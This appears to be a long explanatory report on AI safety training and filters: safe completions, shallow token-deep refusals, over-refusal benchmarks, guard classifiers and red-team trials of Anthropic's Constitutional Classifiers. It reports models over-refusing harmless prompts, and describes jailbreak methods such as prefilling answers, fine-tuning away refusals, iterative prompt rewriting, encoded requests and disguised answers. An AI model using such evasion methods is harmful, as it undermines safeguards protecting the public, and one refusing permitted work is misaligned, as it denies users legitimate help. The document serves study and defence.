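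OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing so that it depends on whether an answer would make harm materially easier, rather than on whether the user is seeking advice or instructions. The model can now answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. Intent still matters when it is explicit. If a user says they plan to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information that it would give to someone else.

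To test the method, the team trained and compared two models that differed only in their safety training. It also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in architecture, data and general ability as well. A model graded four answers to each of about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, and more than half of the prompts were about wrongdoing.

In the controlled comparison, safe completion made answers to dual-use prompts safer. Safety stayed about the same on harmless and malicious prompts, except for a small loss on malicious prompts about wrongdoing. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but some of this gain may come from other differences between the two models.

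Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale in the controlled comparison. This is partly due to the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest mark, so a model that adds safety advice or an alternative to its refusals will score higher. The gains were small on harmless and dual-use prompts, where users have more reason to care about helpfulness.

The remaining unsafe answers were generally less dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled comparison on the same prompts, the two models were equally safe, but the one trained on safe completions was about half a point more helpful.

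OpenAI also hired outside reviewers to compare answers to 2,000 prompts about wrongdoing. Three to five reviewers assessed each comparison, using their own judgement instead of OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Answers rated safe | Rated more helpful than the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

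The difference in safety between the controlled models is small, and Yuan and colleagues treat them as equally safe, but the reviewers rated a third fewer answers as clearly unsafe after safe-completion training. This result is the best evidence for the method because the reviewers did not use the rules OpenAI trains its models on, although OpenAI chose the prompts and ran the study.

OpenAI has kept the safe-completion approach. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the rate of safe completions as its main measure of safety and also reports unnecessary refusals. Astra did better than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on the two measures combined. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two sibling models, still has a section on safe completions. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a newer feature lets Astra refuse more dual-use requests from users flagged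 as potentially high-risk.

Other research aims to improve how models refuse without changing which requests they refuse. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

### Refusals that depend on the first words

A language model writes one token at a time, based on the tokens before it, so an answer that opens with an apology will probably continue as a refusal, and one that opens with agreement will probably provide what the user asked for. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared Llama 2 and Gemma models before and after safety training. It found that the training had mostly changed the first few tokens of an answer, and that later in the answer the safety-trained models behaved much more like the originals.

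Such a refusal is fragile because little in the model's training brings it back to refusing if an attacker gets it past the opening words of its answer. Some services let customers supply the beginning of an answer, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can do the same.

Later fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, even when the data is harmless. Qi and colleagues reported this in 2023 after fine-tuning Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary datasets of instructions and answers. A likely reason is that nearly all the answers in such datasets begin by helping, so the training makes the model less likely to open with a refusal. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data also undid circuit breaking. A deployer that fine-tunes a model on its own customer service records may unintentionally weaken the model's refusals, and should test them again afterwards.

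As one remedy, the 2024 paper proposes a loss for later fine-tuning that lets the model learn from the new data but limits changes to the probabilities of the first tokens of its responses. This helps when the person doing the fine-tuning wants to keep the refusals, but someone who has downloaded the weights to remove the refusals can use the ordinary loss instead.

Developers can also try to make the original safety training affect later parts of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared preference training in stages with standard DPO on three models. The researchers measured how strongly each method suppressed each of the first 128 tokens of 200 unsafe answers. In total, the staged method suppressed them about three times as strongly. Between tokens 20 and 100, where the effect of ordinary safety training has usually faded, average suppression rose from 3.3 to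 9.0. The models trained in stages also better resisted attacks that supply the opening of an answer. However, the threefold figure measures token probabilities, not how often the models gave harmful answers.

A different approach is to check for harm while the model is writing. Chat models use a special marker to open the assistant's turn. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that when this marker is inserted partway through an answer, a simple classifier can use the internal activity it produces to tell harmful answers from harmless ones. The difference became clearer as the answer got longer. The same signal was much weaker in the tokens of the answer itself. A model can thus keep writing a harmful answer even though it carries information that the answer is harmful, and a developer could use that information to stop the model.

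Commercial models' refusals have become harder to bypass. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributes the improvement to new training techniques. OpenAI warns in its system card that the fixed jailbreak prompts it uses were designed to defeat earlier models, which lowers those models' scores. Half of the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, so Astra's high score is not due only to training against familiar attacks.

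### Tests for over-refusal

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless prompts. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses to explain how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty* because of the word "kill". The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses.

XSTest, the best-known test of whether models refuse harmless prompts, has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe prompts that resemble them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page marks it as saturated, because most models now do too well for the test to separate them. OR-Bench-Hard has 1,319 harmless prompts, chosen because earlier models tended to refuse them. FalseReject is newer and harder still.

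In August 2026, Jordan ran six commercial models on these and other public tests (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026). Two judge models from other companies graded each answer, and an answer counted as a refusal only if both judges agreed. The table gives the share of prompts each model refused. The last column is for HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts, so a higher figure there is usually better.

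| Model | XSTest, harmless part | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, model only | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, including filter blocks | 1.6% | 23.6% | 28.7% | 94.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
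| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |

Models that refuse few of the harmless prompts in XSTest refuse between 15% and 45% of those in FalseReject. The rates differ because newer tests such as FalseReject deliberately use prompts that are easy to mistake for harmful ones. Neither test measures the refusal rate in ordinary use, where few prompts are so ambiguous.

The two rows for Opus 5 separate the model's refusals from those of the filter in front of it. On OR-Bench-Hard, the filter accounted for nearly three quarters of the total. It blocked 794 of the 7,664 prompts in Jordan's collection, including 517 from sets labelled harmless. The other models had far fewer blocks, with 146 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5 mini. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Jordan's figures broadly agree for the model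 alone, but users get no answer whether the model refuses or the filter blocks the prompt. Further safety fine-tuning would not correct the filter's mistakes.

The scores also depend on how the grader recognises a refusal. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) uses a common automatic method that compares the start of each answer with a list of standard refusal phrases. Jordan checked a version of this method against the judge models. It gave a higher refusal rate than the judges for GPT-5 mini (32.8% against 20.9%), because that model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers anyway. It gave a lower rate for Opus 5 (7.0% against 11.5%), because that model refuses in a more conversational style.

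A classifier that looks for harmful text can't detect when a model wrongly refuses a harmless question. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that such a refusal contains nothing harmful, so the classifier would correctly mark it as safe.

Judges also need a rule for answers that offer something other than what the user asked for. OR-Bench's grading instructions, which *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reuses, classify these as indirect refusals and count them with the direct ones. This is fair for harmless prompts, since the user still lacks an answer. It also means a model trained on safe completions cannot lower its over-refusal rate just by refusing more politely.

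Some newer tests go beyond single written questions. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* covers tasks such as translating or rephrasing a sensitive text, and counts refusing a harmless task as an error, however harmful the text. Developers may reasonably disagree, since weapon instructions remain harmful when translated. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that take audio input and found much higher over-refusal rates than Jordan did for text, averaging 66.2% for Gemini-2.5 and 48.8% for Qwen3-Omni. Adding a written description of the background lowered the average for every model, so models may be refusing partly because they misjudge what they hear.

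### Scoring harmful and harmless prompts together

A model can get a perfect score on HarmBench by refusing everything, or on an over-refusal test by never refusing. In *Dialectics of Alignment*, an unmodified Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, refused only 1.33% of 913 prompts from the over-refusal test OR-Bench-Hard. That figure alone is not enough to tell whether the model recognises harmless requests or rarely refuses anything.

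Jordan's table shows some of the expected trade-off. Haiku 4.5 refused more of the harmful prompts than any other model, and also more of the harmless ones. But the trade-off is not fixed, since Gemini 3 Flash refused more of the harmful prompts than GPT-5.6 Sol and fewer of the harmless ones. The table leaves out blocks by OpenAI's filter for Sol, which may account for part of that gap.

A refusal rate can mislead even for harmful prompts, because a safe completion that gives general information but leaves out the dangerous details does not count as a refusal. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore measure how often the response is safe. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% of prompts that broke the company's rules, up from 97.27% for Opus 4.

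Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that pairs harmful and harmless requests about the same type of harm. The score averages the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered. Refusals carry more weight because the index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, leaving out bias, manipulation and other areas where the right answer is a matter of judgement. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services and open-weight models without any safety classifiers, as a motivated attacker might use them. The scores therefore reflect what such an attacker would face, and cannot isolate the effect of safety training.

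A combined score makes models easy to rank, but two models with the same score can suit different products. Suppose one model refuses 96% of harmful prompts and answers 80% of harmless ones, while another refuses 86% and answers 90%. Both average 88%. A tutoring service for children would probably choose the first, while a security firm that needs answers to alarming questions might choose the second. Deployers need both rates, preferably measured on prompts from their own subject.

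Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards for vetted users, rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. Safety instructions in the system prompt on Anthropic's website improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Deployers who build on the model directly have to write such instructions themselves.

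## Prompt and output filters on fixed tests

A filter is a separate program from the model it protects, so researchers can test it on its own. They take prompts or answers that people or other models have already labelled as harmful or harmless, run the filter on them, and count the misses and false positives. Much of the published evidence about filters comes from these tests.

### Filter designs

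The simplest filter is a word list, which blocks any text containing a listed term. It takes almost no compute but ignores context. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives the example of a student's question about how not to bomb a test at school, which a list containing "bomb" would block. The same list would pass a request for explosives that avoids the word. Another simple filter blocks text with high perplexity, meaning text that is very improbable according to a language model. This stops strings that look like gibberish, as some automatically generated jailbreaks do.

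Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples and can be small. The classifier in *GLiGuard* (2026) has 0.3 billion parameters. In its developers' tests, its average F1 score on harmful prompts was within 1.7 points of the best, and its delay was as little as a sixteenth of that of guards built on language models. Most classifiers learn the policy from the labels, so a company that changes its rules has to relabel the examples and retrain the classifier.

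Guard models are language models fine-tuned to classify text. According to the documentation page *Llama Guard*, Meta's Llama Guard places the conversation in a template that lists 14 hazard categories, then writes "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the categories involved. Google's ShieldGemma writes only "Yes" or "No". OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which comes in two sizes, accepts any written policy. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) explains that the model reasons about the policy before labelling the text, and that developers can read the reasoning.

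A company can change a rule for this last kind of guard by editing a sentence, but not all such guards follow the edit. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave Llama Guard the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. Llama Guard often passed insults and profanity that the policy defines as rude, while Llama 4, a general model from the same family, flagged them. *LPG* (2026) deleted the one rule that a text broke, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict 64% of the time, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard built to apply custom policies, changed its verdict only 36% of the time.

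The last design prompts a general model, with no special training, to judge whether a text is harmful. It is the quickest to set up and usually the most expensive to run.

### Prompts, answers and images

A prompt filter checks the user's prompt before the model responds. The prompt may show signs of a jailbreak that don't appear in the response, but the filter has to decide without knowing what the response will be. Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, point out that models often respond to a harmful prompt with a refusal or a warning, so a filter that blocks on the prompt alone also stops exchanges that would have ended safely.

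An output filter checks the text the user would receive, so it can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking prompt. By the time the filter runs, the company has already paid to generate the answer. The company must also either hold the text back until the check is complete or cut off a harmful answer that the user has begun to read. Some answers, such as "about two teaspoons", mean little without the prompt, so output filters usually check both.

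For image generators, the output check matters more because an ordinary description can produce a nude or a likeness of a real person. A text classifier cannot inspect the picture, but Llama Guard 4 accepts both images and text. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard that also handles both and lets a company change the guard's policy at run time. The results below concern text and may not carry over to images.

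### Choosing a threshold

The invented figures below are for a filter that scores 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts.

| Blocks scores of at least | Harmful prompts caught | Misses | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 96 | 4 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 88 | 12 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 65 | 35 | 8 |

In the table, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 catches eight more harmful prompts but also blocks 70 more harmless ones. That may be worthwhile for a filter on weapons, but probably not for one on rude language. Comparing two filters by detection alone is unfair, since one may catch more harmful prompts only because its threshold is lower.

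Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, avoided this problem by allowing every filter the same rate of false positives. They work at Reflection, the company that makes Iris, a classifier that gives a separate score for each of 14 kinds of harm. The table shows the share of 1,479 harmful requests that each filter caught.

| Filter | Type | 5% of safe requests flagged | 10% flagged |
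|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | Trained classifier | 78.6% | 88.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Guard model | 66.1% | 74.9% |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | Guard model | 40.4% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | General model | 66.1% | 84.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | General model | 51.2% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | General model | 46.6% | 87.3% |

DeepSeek almost matches Iris at 10% but catches barely half of the harmful requests at 5%. This happens because models that reason before giving a verdict score most texts close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold discards many correct detections along with the false positives. Such a model can be accurate at its default setting but hard to adjust.

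Even a 5% false positive rate would be far too high for a filter that blocks live traffic, where nearly all prompts are harmless. Reflection designed Iris to select logged conversations for review. The safe part of its test includes deliberately ambiguous requests, so ordinary traffic should produce fewer false positives. Ovalle and colleagues advise companies to set the threshold using a labelled sample of their own conversations.

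### Two filters in a row

If a product has both a prompt filter and an output filter, an attack goes undetected only when both miss it:

overall detection = 1 − (prompt miss rate × (1 − output detection rate))

The output detection rate here covers only the attacks that the prompt filter missed. In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) measured these rates for Llama Guard 4, OpenAI's moderation service and their own system, also called GuardrailAgent. Their system uses GPT-4.1-mini to compare each prompt with stored jailbreaks and summaries of known attack strategies, then to compare the answer with stored answers that jailbreaks have produced. They also tested AutoDefense, a group of model agents that checks only answers.

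| System | Prompt miss rate | Output detection rate | Overall detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 56.2% | 3.1% | 45.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.8% | 13.7% | 64.8% |
| GuardrailAgent | 13.7% | 15.9% | 88.5% |
| AutoDefense | – | 47.3% | 47.3% |

Llama Guard 4's prompt filter caught 59.2% of cases, and its output filter caught 13.7% of the remaining 40.8%. Together they missed 35.2% (0.408 × (1 − 0.137)) and detected 64.8%, so the output filter added less than six percentage points. AutoDefense's 47.3% is not comparable with the other output rates because AutoDefense examined every answer, including answers to prompts that a prompt filter would have stopped.

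These figures cover only the jailbreaks in the test that had drawn an unsafe answer from ChatGLM3-6B, a small model with weak safety training. Every answer was therefore harmful by the grader's standard, yet the output filters let through most of those that reached them. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), from the maker of a rival guard, similarly reports that Llama Guard 4 missed 69% of harmful answers in one adversarial test. On Chang and colleagues' full set of jailbreaks, which includes ones that failed, overall detection was 93.9% for GuardrailAgent, 72.0% for Llama Guard 4 and 39.6% for OpenAI Moderation.

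GuardrailAgent's advantage is probably smaller than the table suggests. Its false positive rate on harmless prompts was 1.6%, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4 and 2.2% for OpenAI Moderation, the highest. Llama Guard 4 could have caught more attacks at a lower threshold. GuardrailAgent also depends on similarity to known attacks. It caught all the prompts that used two well-known fixed templates, but only 70% to 91% of those from two methods in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt. But it can learn from its misses. When the team started it with empty stores and added each attack that only the output check had caught, the share of attack prompts it detected rose from 3% to 80% after about 90 attacks.

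It is also slow. Checking the prompt takes 6.8 seconds on average and checking the answer takes another 3.6, so the two checks add more than ten seconds and about $0.009 to a request that passes both. AutoDefense adds 8.0 seconds. Llama Guard 4, by contrast, took a median of 86 milliseconds per check in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*. A ten-second delay might be acceptable for a report that takes minutes to write, but hardly for ordinary chat.

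### A gate that limits every later layer

Companies can save time and reduce false positives by running slower checks only on suspicious prompts. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, tried this with two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier called a risk gate scored each prompt, and only the prompts it flagged received any protection. The gate classified 116 of 300 harmful requests from HarmBench as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of successful attacks.

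An output filter can still catch an attack that an ordinary prompt filter misses, but an attack that this gate missed also skipped every later protection. If the 116 cleared requests succeeded at the same 34% rate as requests to an undefended Qwen, about 39 of the 300 attacks (13%) would get through even if the layers behind the gate were perfect. Classifier cascades, in which a first stage that uses little compute decides what a more compute-intensive stage will examine, have the same limit.

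Bayoumi and colleagues removed the gate and applied two layers to every request. The first layer encloses the prompt in markers, tells the model to treat everything inside them as data rather than instructions, and adds a safety reminder. In the second, the same model is given its answer in a new context, without the user's prompt, and replaces it with a refusal if it classifies the text as harmful. On the fixed test, the two layers reduced the attack success rate from 34.0% to 9.7% on Qwen and from 21.7% to 4.0% on Llama.

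On Qwen, the output check provided most of the advantage over a single layer. Without it, the prompt defences together would have left 18.3% of attacks successful, only slightly below the 20.3% for the markers alone. The output check cut the rate to 9.7%. Combining prompt defences adds little because each relies on the model following an extra instruction while it processes the attacker's text, whereas the output check does not process that text.

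The filters also caused more refusals of harmless requests. On the harmless part of XSTest, the refusal rate rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. The output check caused only 16 of Qwen's 49 false refusals and 4 of Llama's 64, so a company might get a better tradeoff by keeping that check and weakening the changes to the prompt.

### Side effects on accuracy, refusals and cost

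Defences can also make a model worse at its ordinary work. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested 11 defences on six small open-weight models. The table gives some of their results for Mistral-7B. Self-Defend examines the request before the model answers it, and SmoothLLM runs the model on several altered copies of the prompt. The refusal figures count only complete refusals.

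| Defence | Unsafe prompts accepted | Ordinary questions refused | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | School maths accuracy | Law accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 55% | 24% |
| Perplexity filter | 27.5% | 43.3% | 11.6% | 55% | 24% |
| Llama Guard | 25.5% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 55% | 9% |
| Self-Defend | 1.0% | 67.7% | 80.8% | 1% | 23% |
| SmoothLLM | 27.5% | 3.5% | 2.4% | 44% | 24% |

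Self-Defend stopped nearly all the unsafe prompts but made the model almost useless. Llama Guard did not affect accuracy in maths but cut it in law to about the level of guessing. Newer versions of Llama Guard treat specialised legal and medical advice as a hazard, which would explain the loss if the team used one of them. The effects also vary by model, and on Llama-3.1-8B, Self-Defend did not reduce maths accuracy.

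The perplexity filter made Mistral refuse ordinary questions more than 20 times as often and barely changed its response to unsafe ones. This makes it hard to accept Zhang and colleagues' advice that simple rules such as this filter are often the safest default for general-purpose assistants, which they base on the rules preserving accuracy with little overhead. A different threshold might help. XSTest was also an unfavourable test for the perplexity filter and SmoothLLM, because its unsafe prompts are in plain English and both defences mainly target jailbreaks with strings of odd characters.

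SmoothLLM used the most resources of the defences because it generates several answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, it increased delay and energy use by more than 400%. Llama Guard generates little text but has a long template, so it mainly increased the amount of input the model had to process.

### General models against specialised guards

Some researchers think that specialised guards are no longer worth using. The French AI safety centre CeSIA argued in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* that detecting misuse takes the same broad understanding as other language tasks, so the most capable general models should do it best. In early 2025 it compared several commercial and open guards with general models that it asked to classify prompts as harmful or benign, and the general models did better. Several of the guards had learned to recognise jailbreaks rather than harmful content, so they flagged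 a request for a hot chocolate recipe inside a jailbreak template but passed direct questions about making a bomb.

The comparison was not quite fair to Prompt Guard and LLM Guard. Both scored zero on direct requests about some of the most dangerous subjects, but their makers designed the tested versions to detect jailbreaks and planted instructions. CeSIA replies that a real product has to handle every kind of misuse. It also acknowledges that it tested only a few systems and had no access to the filters the largest developers use on their own models.

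Later tests partly support CeSIA. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) found F1 scores of 0.12 for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, 0.23 for PromptGuard and 0.80 for gpt-oss-safeguard. General models with a carefully written prompt did better than all three. In *SafePyramid* (2026), which tests how well models apply written policies, GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead of the larger gpt-oss-safeguard, and both did badly at the hardest level. In OpenAI's own test, however, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3% accuracy and GPT-5 scored 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

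The strongest evidence on the other side is the Iris comparison. Iris, a trained classifier, beat three recent general models at both false positive limits, even though they used 5 to 14 times as much computing power. However, Reflection wrote the test and trained Iris on the policy that determined the right answers, while the general models had only a written copy of that policy. None of the three was a leading commercial model. On public prompt sets, Iris and the general models scored within a point of each other after labels that conflicted with Reflection's policy were removed.

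General models therefore no longer detect better overall than the best trained classifiers, but they need no labelled data and adapt faster to new rules. They are expensive to run in a filter that has to examine every request. One reader replied to CeSIA that having a model monitor itself roughly doubles the computing bill. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the company's own guard model for subtle subjects, for risks with too few examples to train a good classifier, and for uses where a well-explained label matters more than speed. A company with a stable policy, plenty of labelled examples and heavy traffic has good reason to train a classifier.

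### Repeated attempts, leaked tests and disputed labels

A fixed test tries each attack once, but a real attacker who fails can rephrase the request. Bayoumi and colleagues measured the difference by having another model write up to ten prompts for each harmful request, revising the prompt after each failure. The table gives the share of the 300 requests that succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen, fixed test | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, fixed test | Llama, ten attempts |
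|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Markers around the prompt | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Both, with output check | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The fixed test exaggerated the protection and could also mislead a company choosing between defences. On Llama, the reminder and the markers looked equally good on the fixed test, but when the attacker could try again, the markers failed about twice as often as the reminder. On Qwen, most of the attacker's gain came from the extra attempts rather than from studying the replies. In a sample of 100 requests, an attacker that never saw the replies defeated the layered defence on 41, compared with 48 for one that did. The attacker was also limited to ten attempts, and a determined person could make many more.

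Prompts from public tests can also end up in a filter's training data. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared guard models on public prompts and on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best on the public prompts, fell from 91.0% accuracy to 33.8%, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%. Such leakage is one possible cause, but Young could not prove it, and the new prompts also differed in kind from the public ones. Many presented the request as business or research, and one published example was a question about what security measures protect against social engineering, a request many policies would allow.

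In *GuardNet* (2026), a detector from the company ProtectAI had a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data, but 0.000 on 200 prompts that were new to it.

The labels depend on somebody's policy. Ovalle and colleagues had two models compare the labels in public test sets with Reflection's rules, and both models disagreed with the label on 16% of the prompts overall and 42% of those in HarmBench. The disputed labels aren't necessarily mistakes. *CourtGuard* (2026) points out that each dataset has its own definition of harm, and that some datasets record whether an attack worked rather than whether a text breaks a rule. To get consistent labels, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, assembled 32,460 human-labelled samples under a single set of 15 categories, though these categories are also a policy.

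Qwen3Guard labels some texts "controversial" instead of safe or unsafe, which leaves open whether to count them as harmful. In Reflection's test, with the same model and prompts, 29.3% of safe requests were flagged when controversial texts counted as harmful and 5.9% when they counted as harmless.

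## Red-team trials of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

When Bayoumi and colleagues let an attacker rewrite each failed prompt, far more attacks got past their defences than on a fixed test. Anthropic has run much longer trials of its own filters, the Constitutional Classifiers, by paying people to attack them. These filters block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Outsiders attacked the filters, but Anthropic built them, chose the questions and designed the grading, so it was evaluating its own product.

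The attackers were looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Constitutional Classifiers* that this kind is the most worrying, because someone without scientific training would need many detailed answers to make a weapon and could not tell which ones were wrong. In their simplified model, an attacker without a universal jailbreak has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting one at every step of a ten-step process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This figure is only an illustration, because the model assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, which real ones are not.

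### The 2025 system

Sharma and colleagues began with a set of written rules, which they call a constitution. It lists forbidden subjects, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as high-school chemistry. The permitted list, like the harmless prompts in a safety dataset, limits over-refusal. The team turned the rules into training data in several steps:

1. A model without refusal training writes prompts on every subject in the rules, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
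2. A second check, also by a language model, removes any accidental refusals.
3. The team multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. A model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks invents new ones.
5. The team adds ordinary harmless prompts from contractors to keep false positives down.

To cover a new danger, Anthropic can therefore edit the rules, generate new data and retrain, without asking people to relabel thousands of examples.

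The team trained two classifiers on this data, one for prompts and one for answers. As the model wrote an answer, the second classifier estimated after each token how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold. During training, the team gradually replaced the estimate at each token with the highest estimate so far, because stopping an answer was irreversible.

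### The bounty and the public challenge

Anthropic ran the first trial through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 of them actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

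To grade the answers, the team first put each question to a model without safeguards. Another model turned the main points of that model's answers into a scoring rubric. An attacker's answer passed if it scored at least half the average score of the answers given without safeguards.

None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report passed on more than five, and no attacker passed on more than six even with their reports combined. Many of the best results came from exploiting the rubric. Some attackers reworded the question until it sounded harmless, and others got answers that scored points by being very long. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers would have been much less useful than their scores suggest.

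The team also replayed a sample of the attackers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding the prompt classifier reduced the success rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. On these prompts, the filters gave far more protection than safety training did.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable. A filter that blocks so much is also hard to get past. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version from a smaller model, with a longer list of permitted subjects and rules for chemical weapons only. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%. The guarded model refused over 95% of a set of automated jailbreaks that were not used in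 training, compared with 14% for the model alone. The attackers in the bounty did not test this version.

In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post with the same title as the paper, reports that 339 people passed at least one question and estimates that they spent 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

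The challenge was easier than a real attack in one respect, because an automatic grader told participants whether each answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them.

### Reading the answer with its prompt

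*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes further attacks that exposed two weaknesses in the design, and a new system built to resist those attacks. An attacker could spread a request through harmless-looking material so that the prompt classifier missed it. An attacker could also have the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to a classifier that had not seen the prompt.

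Such tricks give the attacker worse answers, because the model has to do extra work to decode the question or disguise the answer. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried the team because it suggested that someone could find a third that lowered the model's score even less.

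Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It checks the prompt first, then rechecks the exchange in batches of tokens as the answer grows. A code word that looks harmless in the answer is easier to recognise next to the prompt that defined it. The team did not have to train a new model, because their existing prompt classifier worked well when also given the answer. But it was larger than the old output classifier, and running it over every answer raised the cost of the safeguards by 50%.

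### A two-stage cascade

To reduce the computing required, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the large one. The small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the large classifier, which determines whether to block them. A false positive at the first stage uses some extra computing but does not inconvenience the user, so the team could set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's internal collection.

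The small classifier costs about a third as much to run as the large one, and about 10% of traffic goes on to the second stage. If the large classifier costs one unit per exchange, the bill for 1,000 exchanges is

first stage: 1,000 × 1/3 = 333 units
second stage: 100 × 1 = 100 units

The total is 433 units, compared with 1,000 for running the large classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 333 of the 433, or 77%. Cunningham and colleagues report a larger saving, a factor of 5.4 compared with the original exchange classifier, but updating the large classifier and the software around it accounted for a factor of 3.

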